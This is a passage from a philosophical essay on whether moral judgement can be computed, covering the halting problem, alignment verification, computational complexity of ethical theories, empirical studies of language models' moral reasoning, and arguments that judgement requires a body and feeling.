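Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, warns that philosophers have used "incommensurability" for "a jumble of loosely related ideas", and some of these ideas are easier to program than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two from James Griffin. In the first, trumping, even the smallest amount of one value outweighs any amount of another. A program can handle this by comparing options on the first value and using the second only to break ties. In the weaker idea, discontinuity,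 enough of one value may outrank any amount of another. A program can handle this too, once someone sets the threshold.

Incomparable options do not prevent a moral function from existing either, since its output can be "either choice is permissible". But the function cannot work by giving each option a single number, because any two options would then be either ranked or exactly equal.

### Moral reasoning and the halting problem

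If right verdicts exist, a machine could in one sense certainly compute them, at least for claim forms of limited length. A form that holds 1,000 characters from a set of 100 can be filled in 10<sup>2000</sup> ways. A finite table listing the right verdict for each would be an algorithm, even though nobody could store it or know what to write in it. So an argument that no algorithm could give the right verdicts has to concern cases of unlimited length or number.

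Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine for any program whether it will eventually stop. Suppose a checking program could always do this. A programmer could then write a second program that runs the checker on its own code, loops for ever if the answer is "it stops", and stops if the answer is "it runs for ever". The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no checker can always be right.

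Passamonti's *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* (2024) applies this result to machines that learn their moral principles from examples. He recasts a moral problem as an "algorithmic moral question", one in a form that a machine can process, and requires the machine's moral judgements to be consistent with one another. A machine checking for this consistency might never finish, and Passamonti argues from Turing's result that it cannot determine in advance whether it will reach an answer. His example is a military drone that has to choose between actions and may never reach a decision. He concludes that a machine with this limitation is not a moral agent, although he concedes that some of the drone's decisions are computable.

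The concession seriously weakens the argument. Turing proved that no single method can determine for every program whether it will stop, though we may still be able to find out whether a particular one will. Passamonti writes that computers are "inherently incapable of predicting the outcome of their algorithms before executing them". But a program that counts to 100 and then stops will clearly stop, and another program can verify this. To show that the drone may never decide, Passamonti would need to show that the drone's own program can run forever.

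A drone's designers can prevent it from deliberating forever by giving it two seconds to reach a verdict and programming it to hold fire if it hasn't reached one by then. Developers already do something similar with language models, which could in principle produce text without end. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains that the usual solution is to force the model to stop after a fixed number of steps. Holding fire may be a mistake, since it could leave a convoy undefended, but human commanders also face the problem of choosing a good default.

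Passamonti's argument also works only if people are free of the limit, and Moor doubted that they are. Suppose a program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians have been trying since 1742 to prove that no such number exists, which would mean that the program never stops. People have no known method for settling every question of this kind, and they sometimes deliberate until it is too late to act. If a moral agent must be certain of reaching a verdict in every case, there may be no human moral agents. Passamonti could reply that human moral thought is not computation, but the halting problem doesn't show this, so the reply would need a separate argument.

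### Checking programs for ethical behaviour

The more limited conclusion that no general procedure can check every possible program for ethical behaviour still holds. Any program X can be built into a benefits system that treats claimants properly while X is running but starts refusing everyone whose surname begins with M if X ever stops. This system always behaves well exactly when X runs for ever, so a checker that worked for every system of this kind would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

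Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, meaning any property that some programs have and others lack. The proof reproduced in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the same method, building a program whose behaviour depends on whether another program halts. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) concludes that automated content moderation, code review and the verification of "aligned" AI can never give total guarantees.

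That is true of a tool that must work on any program, but engineers can build a particular system so that they can prove things about it. Melo and colleagues describe one way to do this. They assume a judge function, a program that takes an input and an output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable. The AI system runs the judge on each output before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the system substitutes a default that the judge accepts. This makes any model that is guaranteed to stop provably acceptable by the judge's standard, but the system takes longer to run and gives some useless answers.

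The guarantee may not hold for an agent, a system that runs a language model repeatedly and acts on its outputs. Even if the model always stops, the loop around it may never end, and a judge that examines one output at a time may miss harm done by a series of them. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of steps. They stress that this makes it possible in principle to check the system's alignment but does not make the system aligned. The method also requires somebody to write the judge function. For ethics in general, that function would have to test whether verdicts are right, so writing it would mean settling the disagreements described above.

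### How long the calculation would take

A problem that an algorithm can solve may still take far too long. Imagine a coordinator who must decide after a flood whether to open each of 40 village halls as a shelter. If the halls don't affect one another, she can consider each one separately, and she has only 40 decisions to make. But if they share doctors, drivers and generators, the value of opening one depends on which others are open. To be sure of finding the best plan, she may have to compare every combination, and each extra hall doubles their number. A computer that evaluates a million plans a second would need:

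| Yes/no choices | Possible plans | Time to check them all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | About 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | About 1.1 trillion | 12.7 days |
| 60 | About 1.2 million trillion | About 36,500 years |

A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more halls in the same time.

Stenseke compares ethical theories using computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square. The flood problem is intractable because the number of plans grows exponentially.

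Consequentialist theories, which judge actions by their outcomes, are hard to compute. Stenseke first assumes the machine has an oracle that instantly gives the value of any plan's outcome. Choosing the best single action or pair of actions is then easy. But if the machine may combine any number of actions, exhaustive search takes exponential time even with the oracle. Four possible actions give 15 plans, or 64 if the order of the actions matters. Ten give 1,023 plans, or almost ten million if order matters.

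Without the oracle, the machine also has to predict what each plan would cause. Stenseke illustrates this with a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit people unless someone diverts it. His version includes the causes of the accident: whether it is a public holiday, whether it is raining, how many operators are on duty and how stressed they are. The calculation is manageable with eight variables, but for large networks of causes, working out a probability exactly is NP-hard in general, and so is approximating it. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which most computer scientists believe there is no fast general method.

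If the machine also can't fully observe its surroundings and must plan for an unlimited future, finding the best policy is undecidable, meaning no algorithm solves every such problem. This result is more relevant to ethics than Passamonti's use of the halting problem, because a strict utilitarian might want the best policy for an unlimited future. But it again concerns the general problem, and particular cases may be easy.

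Deontological theories, which judge actions by rules or duties, seem to require much less computation. Stenseke reports a study by Lindner and colleagues of how hard it is to compute whether a plan is permissible. Under deontological principles, the time required grew in proportion to the size of the problem. The utilitarian version was PSPACE-complete, a class of problems that computer scientists believe are harder than even the hardest problems in NP.

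How much computation a moral rule takes depends on what the machine already knows. Stenseke considers the Golden Rule, that people should treat others as they would like others to treat them. An agent who consults only her own preferences can apply it quickly, but then a judge who would hate to go to prison could never send anyone there. If the agent has to consider everyone affected, checking two possible actions against five preferences for each of 8 billion people takes 80 billion checks, which a computer could do within a day at a million checks a second. Finding out what 8 billion people prefer is a much bigger task. A simple rule such as "do not harm others" also assumes that the machine can recognise harm, just as the rule about good cause assumes that a caseworker can recognise good cause.

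Calculating more does not always lead to better behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each gain by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if both betray. If perfectly rational players know how many rounds they will play, they betray each other from the start. Both will betray in the last round, because betrayal can no longer be punished, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Stenseke cites a proof by Abraham Neyman that cooperation can be stable among players whose memories are too small to count the rounds.

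Stenseke connects virtue ethics, which is concerned with character and practical wisdom, with machine learning, since both emphasise learning from experience. A trained system can respond quickly to a new case because most of the work happened during training. Learning theory gives an estimate of how many examples it needs:

n = (1/ε) × ln(|H|/δ)

Here |H| is the number of candidate rules, ε is the highest error rate the designer will tolerate, and δ is the risk of exceeding it that she will accept. With a million candidate rules, a 5% error limit and a 1% risk of exceeding it, the system needs about 370 labelled cases. That is surprisingly few, but the estimate assumes that a correct rule is among the candidates, that future cases resemble the training cases, and that the labels are right. In ethics, the last assumption is the hardest to defend. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) argues that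 training a moral model on crowd-sourced judgements without an ethical framework rests on a category error.

The estimate also leaves out the work of finding a good rule among the candidates, which can itself be intractable. No learning method does well on every possible pattern. For example, every method of predicting whether the next day will be sunny or rainy is right half the time when averaged over all possible sequences of sunny and rainy days. Learning works because designers make assumptions about which cases are alike, and Stenseke argues that in ethics those assumptions need a moral justification. He also acknowledges that deep learning often works much better in practice than the theory can explain.

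### Settling for a good enough answer

Stenseke concludes that "perfect moral machines are impossible". By a perfect machine he means one that always finds the exact answer its moral theory requires, and by that standard his conclusion is well supported. It is less relevant to whether a machine could be good enough to use, because complexity results usually describe the worst case, and many real problems are small or have a structure that makes them easier. With four halls, the flood coordinator has only 15 ways to open at least one.

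The usual reply to intractability is to approximate. The coordinator might open the hall that would help the most people, then the one that would help the most additional people, and so on until she runs out of doctors. With 40 halls this takes at most 820 comparisons, and it will often produce a good plan. People rely on shortcuts like this all the time. Tasioulas calls it a fantasy that people can survey all their options and calculate which would maximise well-being. As Stenseke notes, Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick all treated the utilitarian principle as a standard for judging actions rather than a procedure for choosing them.

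Approximation has limits too. Stenseke imagines a dilemma in which the best solution has a moral value of 100 and the best approximation reaches only 50. Whether 50 is acceptable is a moral question, and the answer may differ between planning a bus route and allocating ventilators. Some problems are hard even to approximate. In one of his examples, a kindergarten manager with fewer babysitters than children must keep reassigning the babysitters to minimise mischief, while the unwatched children keep changing what they are doing. In its general form, this problem has no efficient method that is guaranteed to come close to the best answer, and human managers work without one too.

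Stenseke proposes that a moral theory should not demand calculations that are intractable for the agents meant to follow it. He thinks this would also help separate wrongdoing from incompetence. If nobody in the coordinator's position could have found a better plan before the water rose, it would be unfair to blame her for missing it. A machine's designers would have less of an excuse, because they could decide in advance how long it would search and what it would do when time ran out.

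## What tests of language models show about moral judgement

Experiments can partly answer whether a machine's moral verdicts are good enough to use, and researchers have been testing language models on moral cases for several years. In 2021, Liwei Jiang and colleagues introduced Delphi, an early system built by training a language model on crowdsourced judgements about everyday situations. A user could describe an action and get back a verdict such as "it's wrong".

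Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that most tests of language models count how often the models' verdicts match people's. A program could predict people's verdicts perfectly and still reason badly. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Discerning What Matters*, using a comparison from arithmetic. A program that predicted every answer people give to maths questions would also reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller.

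Kilov and colleagues also describe 2022 experiments by Albrecht, Kitanidis and Fetterman on language models that could outscore people on sets of ethics questions. The models still made moral errors that people rarely make, and the experimenters could reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content. For example, a benefits system might approve the claim "I filed late because my son was in hospital" but refuse "Owing to my son's stay in hospital, I missed the deadline". If only one of those verdicts is right, the system computes the wrong function.

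### Ready-made cases and cluttered ones

Later studies asked people to rate a model's advice or reasoning. Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared a language model's advice with an expert ethicist's and found that the model could rival the ethicist in perceived moral expertise. The study measured perceived expertise, so high ratings may partly reflect how well the advice was written. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for people's tendency to sense a mind behind fluent language, much as they see faces in clouds.

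Kilov and colleagues divided moral reasoning into five tasks and compared models with people on each. The tasks were to pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why each matters, reach an overall judgement, and say what further information would help. The first experiment used 12 short vignettes from published collections. Six models responded to all of them, and 22 members of the public responded to three each. The researchers then chose the best human response to each vignette, and 590 other people compared responses in pairs without being told to favour any moral theory.

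From these comparisons, the researchers gave each model a score, with the human responses fixed at zero. The scores work like chess ratings:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(a − b)</sup>)

Here a and b are the scores of A and B. GPT-4o scored 0.33 for picking out relevant features, so an assessor would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the human responses on any of the five tasks.

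The second experiment used 12 new scenarios. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite stories from an unpublished collection to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. A moral philosopher then selected the best 12. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the human responses at picking out what mattered. The table shows how often an assessor would prefer each model's answer on that task:

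| Model | Ready-made vignettes | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", but the gaps are modest, and assessors would still prefer the weakest model's answer about two times in five. The models were also competing with the best of several human responses. The experiment cannot show that the irrelevant details caused the drop, because the stories and the assessors changed too. Most assessors in the first group lived in North America, while most in the second lived in Britain.

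The second experiment also included professional philosophers, whose responses did no better than the public's on any task. Training in moral philosophy may not help with everyday cases. Alternatively, the assessors may have been unable to recognise better reasoning, which would also make their ratings of the models less informative.

### Newer models and irrelevant information

The models in those experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the experiments on newer models. It tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It compared each model's responses to the same case with and without irrelevant material, so a difference between stories could not explain the result.

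The researchers generated 1,000 cases and asked each model to list every morally relevant feature. They then repeated the request after adding an emotional anecdote, irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history. To compare the lists, they used a program that turns text into a string of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A similarity of 1 means the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

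A model's lists with and without the added material had an average similarity of 0.80 to 0.86. For lists from unrelated cases, the average was 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model. The added material often changed how many features a model listed, but the features themselves seemed to stay much the same.

This result is more encouraging than the 2025 one, but the test was different. It had no human comparison and measured whether the lists were stable, not whether they were correct. The researchers acknowledge that a model could pass by giving the same generic list every time. An average can also hide a serious omission. If nine of ten features had a similarity of 0.88 and the tenth, the child's hospital stay, had only 0.50, the average would still be 0.84.

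*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested how models choose between actions when a moral question follows a short emotional passage, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic. Some questions had a clear answer, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. On these, unpleasant passages lowered one model's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average.

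That model was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers set by training), which is tiny by current standards. Neutral and pleasant passages also made its choices worse, so much of the drop may have come from the extra text rather than its emotional tone. Across the models tested, unpleasant passages lowered the probability by little more than 10 points compared with neutral ones. GPT-4.1, the only one of the four that was not a small open model, often showed no significant change. Letting models reason before answering reduced the effect but did not remove it, and telling them to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help.

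Newer models can still be very sensitive to wording when they have to act. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) put nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge of simulated decisions. In one scenario, a system monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review before intervening. The researchers wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at five levels of seriousness and ran each version 100 times.

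For eight of the nine models, paraphrasing alone changed how often the model took the action by more than 50 percentage points in at least one scenario. The largest change was 99 points, so the model almost always acted under one wording and almost never under another. The researchers chose dilemmas with two defensible options, so neither answer is necessarily wrong, but a change of synonyms is no reason to switch between them. The study used only three scenarios, too few to show how common such large changes are.

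Together, these studies suggest that a model may list the same considerations when the wording changes but still reach a different decision. A benefits office that tested only whether its model mentioned hospital stays could miss this.

### MoReBench and the dispute over rubrics

The MoReBench test tries to assess reasoning more directly than tests that focus on outcomes, a contrast drawn by Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) in *MoReBench*. The original study, by Chiu and colleagues in 2025, collected 1,000 moral dilemmas and had professional philosophers write a rubric for each, listing what a good analysis should do. Another language model then checks each answer against the rubric, one criterion at a time. Even the strongest models typically satisfied only 60–75% of the weighted criteria.

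Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that this comparison is unfair. The philosophers were listing everything a good analysis might cover, while the models were writing a single answer, and a good answer can leave things out. Lazar had also worked on the more pessimistic experiments of 2025. He and Zhu gave models the philosophers' task of writing a rubric for each of 100 dilemmas, then measured how much of the philosophers' rubrics the models had captured:

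| Model | Captured when writing a rubric | Score for an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 83.1% | 58.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 81.2% | 54.4% |

As Zhu and Lazar expected, the frontier models (the first, second and fifth rows) did much better at this than at open-ended answers, but so did the small models. Two of the small models captured more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the smallest Llama came within eight points of Claude Opus 4.6. In open-ended answers, by contrast, every frontier model beat every small one by almost ten points or more.

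Zhu and Lazar infer that even small models know most of the relevant considerations, and that later training affects how well they use them. They may be right, but then writing rubrics is a poor test of judgement. Almost any late claim raises many of the same considerations, including the claimant's hardship, equal treatment, the purpose of the deadline, honesty, and the effect on future claimants. A model could list them all without being able to tell which should decide this claim. McDowell's kind person would get full marks for listing both the party and her friend's trouble, even if she could not see which was salient.

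The two philosophers also criticise the original rubrics. MoReBench's rubric writers were told to write criteria that most good answers would meet, but GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as too specific and rewrote them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking its work. The average score of 13 models then rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Some of the original criteria combined several demands, so an answer could fail for missing one small detail. Others required the answer to explain how a consideration affected the conclusion, which is demanding but close to what moral judgement involves. The new rubrics may be fairer, but they hardly distinguish between models, since one with only 4 billion parameters scored 89.0%, less than three points behind the best.

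Zhu and Lazar also report that the models' rubrics contained more than twice as many unique points as the philosophers'. Most of the difference came from advice about framing and practical wisdom, such as connecting the reasoning to the conclusion. The philosophers had slightly more unique points about consequences, harm and benefit (917 against 878). Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

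According to MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, tests reach different conclusions partly because they define moral competence differently. One side of the dispute judges a model by what it can list, and the other by what it includes in an answer.

### Whether models rank wrongs consistently

Weighing considerations seems to require some idea of which matter more. If an agent thinks cruelty is worse than betrayal, and betrayal is worse than disrespect, it should think cruelty is worse than disrespect. Preferences with this property are called transitive. The hospital community's majority preferences were not transitive, because they went in a circle.

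Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, tested whether a single model's judgements can also be circular, with A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. They used seven kinds of wrong, including physical harm, unfairness and disloyalty, at six levels of severity. At each level they asked five models which wrong was worse in each of the 21 possible pairs, then asked again with the order reversed. This produced 60 sets of choices. The models had to reply with a single number, and the researchers read the probability of each reply directly from the model.

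In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable choices fitted a single ranking of the seven wrongs. Only eight sets met a stricter standard, which also required the model to choose the higher-ranked wrong with at least 90% probability in every pair. Six of the eight came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether a model's choices fitted a mixture of several rankings, where the ranking can vary from one choice to the next, but only 13 sets did.

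Wasson and colleagues describe the structure as partial and unstable, but it is still far from random. If coin tosses had decided every pair, only about one set of choices in 416 would have formed a ranking, because there are 5,040 ways to rank seven things and about 2.1 million possible patterns of pairwise choices among them.

The effect of presentation order is harder to excuse. In 26 of 30 comparisons, swapping which wrong came first changed the model's ranking or where it had none. At one level of severity, physical harm fell from worst to second least bad in Grok's ranking, although the descriptions were the same.

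Averaging each model's 12 sets of choices hid these problems. Four of the five models had a tidy average ranking, with physical harm at the top and disloyalty at the bottom, but these rankings matched none of the individual sets. Anyone who saw only the averages would have concluded that the models had a stable moral hierarchy. The same risk applies to any study that averages moral choices, including those of people.

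The experiment has two limits. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more consistent. The experiment also relied on the assumption that any two wrongs can be ranked. Someone who thinks some values are incomparable would expect forced choices between them to be arbitrary, and arbitrary choices can easily be circular.

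### Performance, competence and the facsimile problem

*A Roadmap for Evaluating Moral Competence in Large Language Models* (Haas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Under these definitions, a caseworker who approved a mother's late claim because she liked the mother's handwriting would show performance without competence, since she would have reached a good decision for a bad reason.

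The difference affects what people can expect in the next case. The caseworker will decide wrongly when a deserving claimant has ugly handwriting. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where one of the paper's authors works, gives the example of allocating organ transplants and quotes the paper's claim that competence is "likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

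Haas and colleagues identify three obstacles to testing for competence. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without having the stable commitments that the reasoning expresses. Training text includes moral arguments and perhaps the test questions themselves. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the published vignettes in their first experiment, which is one reason they used unpublished stories in the second.

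One of Shaw and colleagues' examples shows what imitation could look like. They gave a small Qwen model a passage about an unpleasant experience with a roommate, then a scenario to reason about in writing. The model considered whether the experience had put the person in a bad mood and how that might influence the decision. It seemed to be predicting what someone would do, although the question was what to do. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer, but one might expect this mistake from a system whose basic training is to predict text.

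The second obstacle is multidimensionality. Haas and colleagues point out that moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations, whose relevance varies with the context. A test that changes one factor at a time may therefore miss how a model combines them. The tests described above also require someone to decide which details are irrelevant. Shaw and colleagues left out stories about a death in the family because bereavement might excuse a person from ordinary duties, and they concede that they cannot guarantee that the remaining stories are irrelevant. If Dancy is right that a feature can matter in one case and not in another, no list of irrelevant details will hold for every scenario.

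The third obstacle is pluralism. People disagree about morality both between and within societies, so evaluators cannot simply mark a model used worldwide against one society's answers. Wasson and colleagues report that Haas and colleagues want such models to accommodate several sets of moral commitments. Pluralism could justify the lack of a single ranking of wrongs, but not a ranking that depends on which wrong the question mentions first.

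Looking inside models may help with the facsimile problem. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. To find a pattern of numbers associated with care, for example, they recorded a model's internal activity as it processed descriptions of cruelty and subtracted its average activity for other kinds of description. When they added such a pattern to the model's activity as it ran, its responses to questions involving the corresponding value shifted predictably.

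This is evidence against the crudest version of the facsimile problem, in which a model strings together moral phrases without representing moral concepts internally. It is much weaker evidence of competence. A novelist must understand greed well to write a convincing miser, but that does not make her greedy. Similarly, a model could use a concept of care to imitate caring people without giving care the weight it deserves.

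### Whether people would pass the same tests

People's moral judgements also depend on things that should not matter. Shaw and colleagues describe experiments where shoppers were more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and passers-by were less helpful near a noisy lawnmower, although critics dispute what such experiments prove. Wasson and colleagues note that the order and wording of questions can change people's moral judgements. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists other influences, such as how a question frames the outcome, how emotionally vivid it is, and how close the people involved are to each other. Some of these may be morally relevant. For example, many people think they owe more to a sister than to a stranger.

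If nobody could pass a test, failing it would not show that a machine lacks an ability people have. Passamonti's argument from the halting problem had a similar problem. But we can't yet conclude that people fail these tests in the same way as language models. Wasson and colleagues cite a study in which people's moral choices were largely transitive, under statistical models that allow for some variation. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who found amplified cognitive biases in language models' moral decisions. Wasson and colleagues consider it unsettled whether order and wording affect language models more than people.

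More direct comparisons between people and language models would help, but few exist. MoReBench never had philosophers write open-ended answers for others to mark, so, as Zhu and Lazar point out, nobody knows whether a score of 60% is better or worse than a human one. Libert and colleagues had no human participants, and neither did the 2026 study of how stable models' lists are. Reliable human answers are also becoming harder to collect. The 2026 study cites research in which up to 45% of the submissions to an online survey involved a language model, so the human answers used in a comparison may partly come from chatbots.

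Even if a model is no more erratic than a person, its errors may be distributed differently. A caseworker having a bad day may judge harshly while her colleague does not. If every office uses the same model, and a particular phrase makes its judgements harsher, every claimant who uses that phrase is at a disadvantage.

### What the tests imply for computability and judgement

The computability claim is that some procedure gives the right moral verdicts. Models now produce moral analysis that assessors rate as highly as good answers from the public, although nobody wrote down the principles the models use. This is strong evidence against the view that a machine needs a complete moral code before it can produce such analysis. It also suggests that much of what people know about ordinary moral cases can be learned from text.

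The failures do not refute the claim, because a flaw in one model does not show that every possible program would share it. Some of the failures also seem to vary with the model. GPT-5.2 met the strict standard for ranking wrongs in half its sets, while the other four models together met it in two sets out of 48. Still, a model that decides differently after a paraphrase is responding partly to the wording, so it is not reliably computing a moral function from situations to verdicts.

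A model that passed all these tests might still give the wrong verdicts. The network trained on slaveholders' judgements could be perfectly consistent, ignoring foul smells, ranking wrongs in a fixed order and giving the same answer however a question is phrased. Assessors' ratings and philosophers' rubrics bring in moral standards from outside the model, but they are evidence about which verdicts are right rather than a definition of right verdicts.

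The judgement claim is that running such a procedure is itself moral judgement. The most useful tests of this claim change a morally relevant detail and check whether the verdict changes. Libert and colleagues did this in a scenario about a confused elderly customer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade in 96% of runs when it cost very little, but in only 2% when it cost half her monthly pension. That looks like a response to a moral reason. In another scenario, the same model still told a customer what the company's internal documents said about his data, even after being told that the documents contained errors and that he would rather read the published policy. Its responses firmly favoured openness, but did not adjust to a case in which the usual reason for openness no longer applied.

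A person of good judgement would notice, and future models may learn to. That would be much stronger evidence that they respond to moral reasons. But it would not persuade someone who thinks judging also requires being able to feel, suffer or care about the outcome, because a model could get every answer right without doing any of those things.

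## Whether moral judgement needs a body and lived experience

People who think that a machine cannot judge because it cannot feel usually rely on an argument like this one:

1. Good moral judgement requires seeing what matters in a case.
2. Seeing what matters requires feeling, or having felt, such things as pain, fear, dependence and loss.
3. Such feeling requires a living body.
4. AI systems have no living body.
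5. So AI systems cannot have good moral judgement.

McDowell's example of a kind person who sees that her friend's trouble matters more than the party illustrates the first premise. Hardly anyone thinks today's language models have living bodies, meaning bodies that sense, feel, need things and can be harmed. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether feeling requires such a body, and no experiment has settled it. Whether seeing what matters requires feeling is easier to investigate, because some people lack an ordinary feeling and researchers have tested how they judge.

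### Where the argument comes from

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research for decades because he thought human skill does not consist of following rules. He and his brother Stuart described five stages of learning, from novice to expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed her instructor told her. An expert slows down for a bend because she has driven round hundreds of them, and would drive worse if she went back to the rules. The brothers thought that people become good at ethics in a similar way. A child starts with "never lie", and years of praise, blame and regret turn her into an adult who responds to the situation in front of her.

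An essay from CCCB Lab, part of a cultural centre in Barcelona, applies Dreyfus's view to a photograph that Facebook removed in 2016. It shows nine-year-old Kim Phúc running without clothes from a napalm attack in Vietnam. According to the essay, an algorithm had classed it as possible pornography. The essayist argues that recognising the picture as a condemnation of war requires understanding what makes people suffer and how a child feels when flames fall from the sky. Dreyfus thought computers could not have this kind of understanding, but the essayist is agnostic about whether future ones could.

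Dreyfus drew on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who argued in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945) that people perceive the world through what their bodies can do in it. A blind man who is used to his cane feels the kerb at its tip, without having to infer its position from the pressure on his palm. Enactivists such as Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), developed this into a theory of why anything matters to a creature. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is food only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. On this view, nothing could be good or bad for a system without needs.

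Martha Nussbaum's *Upheavals of Thought* (2001) is often cited in support of the same conclusion. She argues that emotions are judgements of value about things that matter to a person's life and that the person cannot fully control. Her main example is her grief for her mother. A daughter who registered the death as a fact and felt nothing would not have fully taken in what she had lost. But Nussbaum doubts that any particular bodily sensation, such as trembling or an ache in the stomach, is essential to grief. Her account therefore gives much more support to the premise that seeing what matters involves emotion than to the premise that emotion requires a body.

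*Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican's January 2025 note on AI, makes a religious version of the argument. It contrasts AI, which has no body and learns from data that include records of human experience, with human intelligence, which grows through "lived experiences in the flesh" (paragraph 31). It concludes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment" (paragraph 32). The word "currently" seems to leave room for later systems, although paragraph 31 describes AI's limitations as inherent. Giving AI a robot body would probably not change the Vatican's view, because the Vatican holds that free will belongs to the soul.

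Dörfler and Cuthbert, in *Dubito Ergo Sum* (2024), say that AI lacks self-doubt, as well as understanding and knowledge grounded in the senses. They recommend leaving most moral issues to people. Self-doubt may well be essential to good judgement, but it isn't obvious why a system would need a body to have it.

### Acquiring moral concepts, applying them and caring about them

The word "requires" in the argument can mean several things. The acquisition claim is that nobody could learn a moral concept such as cruelty without ever having felt anything. The weaker application claim is that someone could learn the concept without feeling but would apply it badly, perhaps by missing the hardship behind a late-filed claim that never mentions it. The caring claim is that someone without feeling might apply moral concepts well and still not care what happened to anyone.

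If only the claim about caring is true, a system without a body could decide every late application for benefits correctly, though its decisions might not count as moral judgements.

It also matters whether the argument requires a judge to feel something while judging or only to have felt it before. A caseworker who broke her leg at ten can know that a broken leg is a good excuse for a late form without wincing when she reads about one. A language model has no past injury to remember, so the argument counts against it on either reading. But research on people usually tests only one of these requirements.

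### Patients with damage to the frontal lobes

The neurologist Antonio Damasio argued in *Descartes' Error* (1994) that people need bodily feeling to make sensible decisions. His somatic-marker hypothesis is that the body learns from past outcomes. When someone considers an option that resembles an earlier choice that ended badly, a change in heart rate or a sinking feeling marks it as bad before they have reasoned about it.

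Damasio, Antoine Bechara and their colleagues tested this with a card game in which players drew from four decks. Two decks paid $100 a card but had occasional large losses, so players lost an average of $250 for every ten cards they drew. The other two paid only $50 a card, but players gained an average of $250 for every ten cards. Healthy players gradually moved to the better decks. They also began to sweat slightly before reaching for a bad deck, and in a 1997 experiment this started before they could explain what was wrong with it. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead involved in emotion, did not sweat in advance and kept choosing the bad decks. Some did so even after they could say which decks were bad.

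Tiago Maia and James McClelland repeated the game in 2004 with more detailed questions and found that healthy players generally knew which decks were better by the time they were choosing well. The sweating may therefore have accompanied this knowledge rather than produced it. The players were also trying to win money for themselves, so the game shows little about moral judgement.

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues, including Damasio, gave moral problems to six patients with damage to the same region. The patients had largely normal intelligence, but their bodies reacted abnormally little to disturbing pictures, and a psychologist who did not know the hypotheses rated five of the six as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose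 brain damage had spared the areas important for emotion.

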